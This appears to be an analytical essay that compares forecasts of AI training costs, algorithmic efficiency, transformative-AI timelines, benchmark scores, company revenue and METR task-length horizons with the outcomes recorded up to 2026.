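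Discussion made the experts' forecasts worse. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Cotra's post *Language models surprised us* (2023), used the tournament's report to show that the experts started much higher than the superforecasters and then came down, while the superforecasters moved up only a little. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that this looked like groupthink. The experts may also have found the arguments about budgets and data convincing. Some forecasters justified low answers by saying that the most expensive experiment might be kept secret, although the question counted unreleased models.

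### What the runs have cost

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, cost $490 million to train. Epoch multiplied 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s by a rental price of about $2 an hour. A second method, based on the chips' loss of value and the price of electricity, gives the same total. Both methods depend on the number of chip-hours, which Epoch inferred from vague company statements, so the true cost could be quite different. Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in mid-2026, according to Epoch.

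The $490 million is nearly five times what the superforecasters expected for 2030, and more than they expected for 2050. It is also more than twice the top of Epoch's default range for 2025. The two simple extrapolations in the table, $346 million and $573 million, came closest.

The outcome for 2024 is less certain. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million that year on the final training runs for its released models, including GPT-4.5. The most expensive of those runs probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while the median forecast was $35 million and the high-end forecast was $70 million.

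In a 2020 report, Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, with $300 million as a conservative figure. She became less confident in 2022, after technology shares fell, but in August 2023 she again wrote that the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. No known run had done so by mid-2026. If Epoch's figure for Grok 4 is right, her $1 billion forecast was too high by a factor of two, while the superforecasters' path was too low by a factor of about 13.

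Cotra's forecasts for earlier years had looked much worse. Hadshar (2023) reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that Cotra thought it quite likely that some run would cost at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and at least $80 million by the end of 2021. The published runs cost $10 million or less. She allowed for this gap by assuming that unreleased models cost two to eight times as much as published ones, but a forecaster in 2022 who compared her forecasts with the published costs had reason to doubt them.

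Cotra based spending growth after 2025 on an estimate of what companies would pay, rather than simply extending a trend. She estimated that a company that expected to build transformative AI would pay $100 billion for the computation in one run by 2040, which implied that spending would double about every two years. She assumed that growth would then slow until spending reached 1% of the largest economy's output, the share that the Manhattan and Apollo projects reached. The method assumes that companies will keep responding to the expected value of AI in the same way, which is a form of regime persistence.

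Hadshar notes in the XPT forecasters' defence that Epoch's evidence came out after they had finished. Epoch published its analysis of algorithmic progress in December 2022 and its work on training costs, including GPT-4's, in 2023. The timing is a good excuse for getting the level of costs wrong, since GPT-4's cost was secret, but a weaker one for getting the growth rate wrong. OpenAI's 2018 analysis and Cotra's report were public, and the teams discussed both. They knew that costs had grown quickly for a decade but predicted that growth would nearly stop.

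Growth in the cost of the largest single run seems to have slowed since then. At 2.4 times a year, a cost of $490 million in 2025 would have become about $1.2 billion in 2026. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the record cost from Epoch's data up to July 2026 and finds that it was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times GPT-4's. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives one reason. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, disappointed despite its size, so companies had less reason to pay for ever larger runs of the same kind. Epoch's Josh You says OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from its rival Anthropic.

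Their total spending on computation kept growing, however. Final training runs took only about a tenth of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on computation for research and development in 2024. The rest went on smaller experiments, generating training data and other research. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computation in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals include the cost of serving customers as well as training.

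One XPT team had suggested that total spending on training might rise a good deal while each run stayed small, because developers would combine many separately trained parts. The team was right about the direction, although the largest run had grown to about ten times GPT-4's cost before growth paused. Extrapolating company spending would have been a better guide to 2026 than extrapolating the cost of the largest run. Epoch AI still expects the big runs to resume, and its *AI in 2030* projects that on current trends the largest models of 2030 will need investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, unless investors lose confidence, governments intervene or chips and electricity run short.

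### Training efficiency

The forecasters were much more willing to extend a trend in question 48, which concerned the computation needed to train an image classifier. AlexNet, a 2012 model, had made a breakthrough at recognising objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. According to a table OpenAI maintained, by May 2019 developers could match AlexNet's performance with 44 times less training computation. The forecasters had to predict how large this factor would be by the end of 2024 and by the end of 2030.

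One team simply extrapolated. A 44-fold gain in seven years is 72% a year, which multiplies efficiency by 8.7 over four years and by 222 over ten:

44 × 8.7 ≈ 382 by 2024

44 × 222 = 9,768 by 2030

The team counted from the end of 2020, so it assumed in effect that nothing had improved since OpenAI's last update. Counting from May 2019 gives about 900 and more than 23,000. Even a forecaster who accepts exponential growth can accidentally assume that a level has persisted, by treating an old figure as current.

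Other teams doubted that the trend would last. One wrote that such fast growth is hard to sustain and usually reverts to the mean. Several forecasters thought researchers had moved on to building larger models and might stop working on this measure. One had found no new submissions to OpenAI's table. Some expected that a good classifier would always need some minimum amount of computation. In another team's summary, an economist objected that models would become good enough that nobody would pay for more efficiency. That team concluded that "stagnation may be just as plausible as further exponential growth".

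Growth rates do tend to revert to the mean if luck produced part of the record. This was a reasonable concern about OpenAI's table, which had only a few entries with long gaps between them, and damping worked well on erratic series in the M competition. But Farmer and Lafond found that years of unusually fast progress in technology costs tended to precede more fast years. In December 2022, Epoch's researchers estimated from a wider set of vision models that efficiency had been improving by a factor of about 2.5 a year (0.4 orders of magnitude), faster than the trend the XPT teams were arguing about.

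The computation needed had halved about every 16 months, and the superforecasters' median forecast was that it would halve every 19 months between 2024 and 2030. This was faster than the two to three and a half years Cotra had assumed, because she thought general abilities would improve more slowly than a narrow task that researchers could work on directly. The superforecasters expected this trend to slow only slightly, though they expected the trend in spending to nearly stop, perhaps because OpenAI's table showed steep growth while the public record of training costs looked flat.

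### The effect on forecasts of transformative AI

Epoch's figures were inputs to its Direct Approach model, an online calculator from May 2023 that estimates when transformative AI will arrive. The model starts from scaling laws, which are fitted relations between the computation used to train an AI model and how well the result performs. By extending these relations, Epoch estimated how much computation would be enough to train transformative AI, with a wide range of uncertainty. The model then projects how much will be available:

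effective computation = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The probability for a given year is the chance that effective computation has reached the requirement by then. The calculation assumes regime persistence, in that the scaling laws must hold far beyond the data. Epoch's default inputs also extrapolate from past growth in spending and efficiency. Epoch offered the results to illustrate what such extrapolation implies, not as its staff's overall view.

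Hadshar replaced Epoch's figures for spending and algorithmic efficiency with those from questions 46 and 48 and changed nothing else in the model. For algorithmic efficiency, Epoch's default was 0.21 to 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, and the superforecasters' forecasts implied 0.09 to 0.2. In the middle of the ranges, spending and algorithms together multiply effective computation by about 4.3 a year under Epoch's inputs and by 1.5 under the superforecasters'. If growth continues at these rates for ten years without meeting a limit, effective computation increases by a factor of about two million under Epoch's inputs and 65 under the superforecasters'.

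| | Epoch's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year of arrival | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Probability by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

The model draws random samples, so these are averages of five runs. Growth in spending affected the result most, closely followed by algorithmic progress, and the starting cost hardly mattered. Underestimating GPT-4's cost therefore did little harm by itself. Expecting spending to grow by less than 11% a year did much more harm, and training costs up to 2025 are strong evidence against that part of the 2065 forecast.

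The results of Cotra's model, which estimates the required computation from comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, moved in the same direction. Hadshar found that with the superforecasters' inputs, the probability that a developer could afford the computation by 2050 fell from about 46% to 20%, and the implied median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. The superforecasters also expected chip prices to fall more slowly, which contributed to the change. In the short run, the price forecasts differed because Cotra counted efficiency gains specific to machine learning, such as less precise arithmetic, which the XPT question did not cover. In the long run, the difference seems to depend mostly on how likely new technologies such as optical computing are to cut prices.

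### Why the superforecasters said 3.75%

In a survey at the end of the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%. With their own forecasts as inputs, the Direct Approach model gives 53%. For the experts, the survey median was 16% and the model gives 65%. The model still gives about 54% with inputs only from superforecasters who answered the survey, so a different mix of respondents does not explain the superforecasters' gap. One passage in Hadshar's post gives 35% instead of 53%, but 35% is the result from Cotra's model.

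Low forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress can explain only a small part of the superforecasters' scepticism. Epoch's 76% is odds of about 3 to 1 in favour, 53% is close to even, and 3.75% is about 26 to 1 against. Replacing Epoch's inputs cuts the odds by a factor of three, and reaching the survey answer takes a further factor of 29. A superforecaster who accepted that training costs had grown faster than expected could therefore still have given transformative AI a very low probability.

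The forecasters did not necessarily contradict themselves. The organisers never asked them to accept the model, and no XPT question covered how much computation transformative AI would need. Hadshar thinks they would very likely have rejected the model's assumptions. The survey also set a demanding test, requiring world output in some year to exceed its earlier peak by more than 15%. The model only estimates when developers will have enough computation. A forecaster can expect them to have it and still doubt that the economy will grow that fast.

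The superforecasters' other answers suggest that their forecasts depended heavily on the definition. They gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. In the survey, they gave a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070. The question defined this as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The 13% is more than three times their figure for transformative AI but far below the model's 53%, so the growth test cannot explain the whole gap.

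The 3.75% is also imprecise. The same group gave only a 3% chance to growth above 15% by 2100, although an event can't be less likely by 2100 than by 2070. We also can't tell from the gap between the survey answer and the model which is closer to the truth. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives about 35% by 2070, 18 points below the Direct Approach. Much of that difference may come from the estimates of required computation, which nobody in the tournament forecast.

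## AI test scores and revenue, forecast and outcome

Forecasts of transformative AI by 2070 will stay unscored for decades, but the XPT's participants also answered questions about the next two or three years. The Forecasting Research Institute scored their forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. A second set of scored forecasts comes from 421 people who follow AI closely and had a very different outlook. At the end of 2024, they predicted how far AI would advance in a year, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

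### Four AI results in the XPT

Three of the XPT's questions asked about scores on benchmarks, fixed sets of problems that researchers use to compare AI models. MATH contains problems from school mathematics competitions. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects, including law and medicine, and QuALITY tests whether a model understands passages several thousand words long. A fourth question asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table gives the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the actual outcomes.

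| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one test of the forecasters than to four. We could multiply the probabilities together only if the outcomes were independent, in which case the experts would have given the whole set about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did.

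In 2021, Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of several benchmark scores from the forecasting site Hypermind. Metaculus, another forecasting site, notes that the MMLU result for June 2022 was 67.5%, well outside the range those forecasters had given. That miss was a warning for the XPT, which opened the same month. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that AI experts and superforecasters in Steinhardt's contest both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, while the superforecasters' were still too low. The best models now score above 90% on MMLU, so a no-change forecast from June 2022 would have been more than 20 points too low.

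### Hydrogen and carbon capture

Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology. In the XPT, they forecast the 2024 cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, and how much carbon dioxide machines would remove directly from the air that year.

| | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen, dollars per kilogram | 4.50 | 3.50 | 7.50 |
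| Carbon dioxide removed, million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The superforecasters' forecast of hydrogen cost was 40% too low, and the experts' was 53% too low. Their forecasts of air capture were too high by factors of 32 and 60, respectively. Existing plants already removed about 0.01 million tonnes a year when the tournament opened, so assuming that this level would persist would have been almost exactly right. A forecast of 0.3 million tonnes made sense only if much larger plants opened on schedule.

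In both fields, the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen and air capture.

Unlike Farmer and Lafond's technologies, these two were not selected for their success. A forecaster who corrected for the pessimism that Meng and colleagues found among energy experts would have done even worse here.

### Two simple algorithms

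Across all resolved questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a statistically significant difference. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The institute compares that gap to the distance between the middle of the field and the bottom 3%.

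Beating the public is a weak test, though. Zarnowitz (1967), in *Yardsticks of Predictive Performance*, pointed out that the size of a forecaster's errors only shows how far the forecasts fall from perfect accuracy, which is unattainable. Comparing them with simple extrapolations is more realistic because it allows for how hard the quantity is to forecast. The institute used a no-change algorithm and a trend algorithm for this comparison, and individual forecasters failed to beat either.

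A mechanical forecast needs a starting year for its trend, and it needs a probability or range to compete with people who gave theirs. The institute's summary leaves out these settings, so it is hard to judge how much the result depends on them. According to the summary, the algorithms did well because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or slow-moving quantities whose trends continued.

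A small calculation shows how unlikely events favour a no-change forecast. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event really has a 2% chance of happening:

expected score of a 0% forecast = 0.02 × 1² = 0.0200

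expected score of a 2% forecast = 0.02 × 0.98² + 0.98 × 0.02² = 0.0196

The forecaster who knows the true risk scores only slightly better on average, entirely because of the rare cases in which the event happens. With 15 independent questions of this kind, the chance that none of the events happens is 74%. The no-change forecast then scores better on every question, even though 0% was the wrong probability for all 15. Scores on such questions can therefore hardly show whether a forecaster estimated the risk well or ignored it.

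When a quantity changes slowly, a no-change forecast is already close, so it is hard to beat. If the quantity grows by 1% a year, repeating the latest figure gives an error of about 2% after two years. To do better, someone adjusting that figure in response to the news has to get the direction right and avoid overshooting. Professional forecasters find this hard too. In VN1, a 2024 forecasting competition, surprisingly few participants beat the no-change forecast, according to Foresight (2025), a journal for forecasting practitioners.

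Taking the median of the XPT participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, more than five times the largest gap between superforecasters and experts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but not that it beat the trend.

A median forecast cancels out individual errors when some people guess too high and others too low, but it cannot remove an error that most of them share. Most participants guessed too low on the AI benchmarks, so the median was too low as well.

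The no-change algorithm must also have done badly on those questions, because under any settings it forecasts that scores will stay near their 2022 values and that no AI system will win an olympiad medal. Its good overall result came from the other questions, so that result is no reason to use it for AI capabilities. The trend algorithm was more likely to do well on the benchmarks, but there were no earlier medals to extrapolate from.

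### Forecasters who expected fast progress

AI Digest, a project that publishes explanations of AI trends, ran the survey at the end of 2024. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and the social network X, so they are not a representative sample of any profession. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. The median respondent expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers to exist by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

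Five of the questions concerned benchmarks that have some connection to automating AI research:

- RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems. A score of 0 is the performance of the code that the AI system starts with, and 1 is a level set by human experts.
- SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects.
- Cybench uses tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions.
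- OSWorld tests simple jobs on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document.
- FrontierMath has several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check.

The survey also asked about the companies' annualized revenue, which is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Respondents predicted each figure for the end of 2025. OpenAI announced a new model, o3, while the survey was open, and the figures in brackets include its scores.

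| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.38% to 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

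Anyone assuming that levels persist would have forecast the starting values. These were further from the outcome than the median forecast on all five benchmarks and on revenue. The margin was small only for SWE-bench Verified, where o3's score was 9 points too low and the median forecast was 7 points too high. On the last question, the starting value was much closer to the outcome than the median forecast was.

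Epoch describes the respondents as mostly right about benchmarks. The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, although the FrontierMath median was accurate partly because errors offset each other. The median was about 30% below the outcome among people who answered before o3 and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. FrontierMath was only weeks old, so the earlier group had a score of 2% and no trend to extend. The later group had seen the score jump to 24%, and some of them probably read too much into one model. Epoch's analyst admits he made the same mistake in May 2025, when he expected a score clearly above 50% by the end of the year and thought 75% was a reasonable forecast.

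Some outcomes don't measure quite the same thing as the starting values. OpenAI measured o3's 24% on FrontierMath, while Epoch's best result for the model was 18.7%. Epoch also measured the 40.7% outcome, so progress on a consistent measure was probably greater than the table shows. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks use live data from the web. The final RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven problems. Because of these differences, misses of a few points are not worth explaining.

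Epoch suggests two causes for the 20-point miss on Cybench, based on the few dozen explanations that respondents gave. Some respondents argued that the tasks looked hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, because evidence of hacking skill would attract scrutiny, but the companies did publish them.

### Scores with a ceiling

To calculate what each score would have been if its trend had persisted, we need an earlier score on the same test. Three of the tests had been out long enough to have one. The best reported scores at their release in 2024 were 12.2% on OSWorld (April), 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified (August) and 17.5% on Cybench (August). RE-Bench and FrontierMath did not come out until November.

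Linear and exponential trends can both pass 100%. A forecaster can avoid this by extending the odds instead, meaning the ratio of problems solved to problems not solved:

odds = score / (100% − score)

If the odds grow by a constant percentage, the score follows an S-shaped curve of the kind Steinhardt recommends for tests and rises fastest around 50%. On Cybench, the odds rose from 0.21 to 0.54 between August and December 2024, a factor of 2.54 in four months. At that rate, the odds would reach 8.8 by December 2025, which is a score of 90% (8.8 divided by 9.8).

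| Forecast for the end of 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | Cybench | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level persistence | 55% | 35% | 24.5% |
| Linear trend | 120% | 88% | 43% |
| Exponential trend | 250% | 280% | 69% |
| S-shaped curve | 95% | 90% | 54% |
| Survey median | 88% | 62% | 60% |
| Outcome | 80.9% | 82% | 72.6% |

The S-shaped curve missed by 14 points on average and the survey median by 13, while level persistence missed by 40. The exponential trend gave impossible scores for two tests but came closest on OSWorld, where the score started furthest below the ceiling. Each trend is based on only two scores, from different models running in different software, so we can't tell from the table which curve is best. But a mechanical rule that never exceeded the ceiling could have matched the several hundred interested people surveyed.

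The respondents wrongly expected the odds of solving a problem to grow faster on SWE-bench Verified than on Cybench. Their median forecasts implied sixfold growth on SWE-bench Verified and threefold growth on Cybench from the scores before o3. The odds actually grew 3.5-fold and 8.5-fold, respectively.

After o3's jump of 17 points, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by only 9 more points in all of 2025. The respondents had sensible reasons to expect fast progress. Programming tasks suit models that reason step by step, companies train specifically to do well on this benchmark, and scores on other tests have often risen quickly after passing the middle of the range. The respondents also allowed for a ceiling, since many of their forecasts were close to 90%.

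The true ceiling is probably below 100%, because separate analyses suggest that between 5% and 10% of the problems are faulty. In Epoch's own tests, 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. Lowering the ceiling to 90% reduces the S-shaped forecast from 95% to 87%, which is still too high. Epoch finds the remaining shortfall slightly puzzling and suggests that it may be due to chance. The last problems may instead be harder than a smooth curve implies.

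The maximum score on RE-Bench is less obvious, because a score of 1 means only that a system has matched the human reference level. Each of the seven problems has its own theoretical maximum, and these average 1.82. Some respondents forecast higher scores than that, apparently because they had not worked out the limit.

Linear extrapolation can still work for a score with a limit if the period is short enough. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, also runs ForecastBench, a test of how well AI models predict real events. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model, GPT-4.5, a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. Models had been improving by about 0.016 a year, and a linear trend implied that they would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January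 2028.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that models had probably reached parity, a few months ahead of the central forecast. The ranges for many of the leading entries overlap, and the scores may shift as more questions resolve. Even so, the linear forecast was much more accurate than assuming that the gap between models and superforecasters would stay the same. The same line would reach a perfect score of zero around 2031, which would require a model to know every outcome for certain.

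### Revenue

Revenue has no limit near enough to matter over a year, so a forecaster can multiply it by a growth factor without getting an impossible answer. The respondents did this and made their largest error. Many assumed that revenue would grow two- to threefold, but it grew about 4.8-fold.

Part of the error came from the starting figure the survey supplied, $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, OpenAI was earning about $5.5 billion a year and Anthropic about $0.9 billion, a total of $6.4 billion.

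| Growth in 2025 | From the survey's $4.7bn | From the updated $6.4bn |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.7bn | $6.4bn |
| Twofold | $9.4bn | $12.8bn |
| Threefold | $14.1bn | $19.2bn |
| Outcome | $30.4bn | $30.4bn |

An XPT team had made a similar mistake when it treated a 2019 figure for training efficiency as current in 2020. But the outdated figure explains only part of the forecast's error, because a forecast of threefold growth from the correct level would still have been 37% too low.

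Epoch also considered whether people had misread the question as asking for total revenue during 2025, which for a fast-growing company would be lower than annualized revenue in December. Of the 33 people who explained their forecasts, nine clearly meant annualized revenue, two clearly meant full-year revenue, and 22 were vague. Since the survey's starting figure was annualized, anyone who multiplied it by a growth factor would have reached the same number under either reading.

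Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the survey, made the same error. She registered her forecasts on 13 December 2024 and later judged them, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. She notes that this is the reverse of the usual assumption that AI does well on tests and then disappoints in use.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Between 70% and 87% of the ranges for the five benchmarks contained it, but only 58% of those for revenue did. A test score of 55% can rise by at most 45 points, which limits how wrong a forecast can be, whereas a company's sales can double or quintuple. A range for revenue should therefore be wide in terms of ratios. If a forecaster's central estimate was threefold growth, allowing for an error of a factor of two either way would give a range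 of $9.6 billion to $38 billion, which includes the outcome.

Revenue also has a ceiling. Another five years of growth at the 2025 rate would bring the three companies' revenue above $70 trillion by the end of 2030, more than half of what the world now produces in a year. But in 2025 the ceiling was too far away to help with a one-year forecast.

### Public concern and risk ratings

Respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and the outcome was 0.625%. A forecast that repeated the 2024 figure of 0.45% would have missed by less than 0.2 points, or about two people in a poll of 1,000. A few respondents forecast more than 5%, because they thought job losses and fears about safety would cause a surge of attention. Epoch suspects that many others picked a round number. A person can also worry a good deal about AI and still name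 prices or immigration as the top problem.

The assumption that levels persist failed completely on another set of questions. OpenAI rates how much its models could contribute to various kinds of serious harm, and the survey asked whether each rating would rise in 2025.

| Type of risk | Change in question | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Rose |
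| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Rose |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Rose |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

A forecaster who assumed that ratings would not change would have been wrong all three times. The respondents did not do well either. Their median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% to every question.

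The respondents' worst forecast concerned weapons. Many argued that a model would struggle to help an expert invent a truly new threat, and Epoch thinks they were right. But a model could also earn the high rating by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training, which fewer respondents expected. Although the rating is partly the company's decision, Epoch thinks OpenAI's GPT-5.2 really had met the standard.

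The no-change rule that did well on the XPT's unlikely events would therefore have failed on OpenAI's ratings. Most of the XPT's events required a government or an armed group to do something drastic, whereas the ratings depended mostly on abilities that were already improving.

### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk

The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts deserve more trust. It divided the XPT's participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Karger and colleagues had found that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about long-run threats, especially from AI, but that the two groups were about equally accurate on short-run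 questions.

The participants answered a few dozen questions, many about events that almost everybody rated as unlikely, so luck accounts for part of each person's score. This noise weakens any correlation and could hide a real connection. The two groups also erred in opposite directions on different subjects. Someone who expects rapid change everywhere would have scored better on the olympiad and worse on air capture, and a single overall score doesn't show either effect.

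But even a perfect measure of short-run accuracy might not predict beliefs about risk. Two people can agree on next year's test scores and disagree about whether high-scoring systems will transform the economy, or whether people will be able to control them. Epoch gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how informative they think benchmarks are about progress towards human-level AI.

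The AI Digest survey is consistent with this. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected them later, but they were no more accurate. Their average accuracy score on these questions was −0.014, against 0.059 for the others (higher is better). If the two groups were equally skilled, a gap at least this large would appear about 39% of the time.

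The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the respondents were about right on benchmarks and had a median date of 2030 for human-level machines, which would "naively" suggest that the world is on track for that date. This inference fails because people with later dates forecast the same benchmarks just as well. To derive a date from scores, a forecaster has to assume a link between the two, which the survey did not test. RE-Bench, for example, gives a model separate, tidy problems with quick feedback, while real AI research can involve many tasks at once and millions of lines of code.

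Three of the project's own staff, who expect fast progress, finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They gained points on Cybench, where progress beat the median forecast, and on public concern, which rose less than the median forecast. Each did worst on a benchmark that improved more slowly than he had predicted. The project and AI Digest ran a second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026, on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Its questions cover all of 2026, so the final scores are not yet available.

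The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If Bostrom does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times as much probability as the superforecasters did. His not doing so would be hardly any evidence for either side, because the superforecasters gave that outcome 99% and the experts 91%.

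## The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the software tasks a model can complete. Unlike most test scores, this measure has no ceiling. Length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the AI takes, which is usually several times shorter. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The AI Futures Project called this "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

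### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 take a person between one and 30 seconds. One of these short tasks is to work out from four file names which file is a shell script. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and the remaining seven are the RE-Bench problems, which the team rated at eight hours each. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, for example, while speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, so that it runs 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

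Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, spending 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and software marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

Models succeed less often on longer tasks. For each model, the team fitted an S-shaped curve to this decline:

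p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls with length. When t equals h, the difference between the logarithms is zero, so p is 50%. If h is 60 minutes and β is 0.86, the model has an 80% chance on a 12-minute task and a 20% chance on a five-hour task. Its 80% horizon is then one-fifth of its 50% horizon, which is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

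A model with a 50% chance of completing tasks of a given length can be much more likely to succeed at some of them than at others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

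### The trend up to 2025

The horizon rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for its o3, released in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate. They trusted this slope more than any single model's horizon, because a task set that happened to be easy for AI would make every model's horizon too long but hardly change the slope.

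Growth looked faster towards the end of the period. The 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days, but the researchers had little confidence in that figure because only seven frontier models came out in 2024 and early 2025. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) says the recent doubling time may be four months.

Kwa and colleagues extended the trend to tasks of 167 hours, a month of full-time work and about the time a new employee takes to become useful. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% range about two years wide. The paper gives the end of the range as mid-2030 in one place and mid-2031 in another, but the stated width fits mid-2030. If the faster trend continued, the date would probably fall in 2027 or even late 2026. The researchers warned that the range excluded the main sources of uncertainty, which were future changes in the trend and differences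 between their tasks and real work.

### Measurements in 2026

At the start of 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In January, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised the figure because recent growth might be faster than the trend (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. By March, Cotra, who had since joined METR, thought her forecast was much too low.

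The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein warned that the figure was "extremely noisy", according to Understanding AI. METR had too few hard tasks. Only five of the 228 in the enlarged set took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

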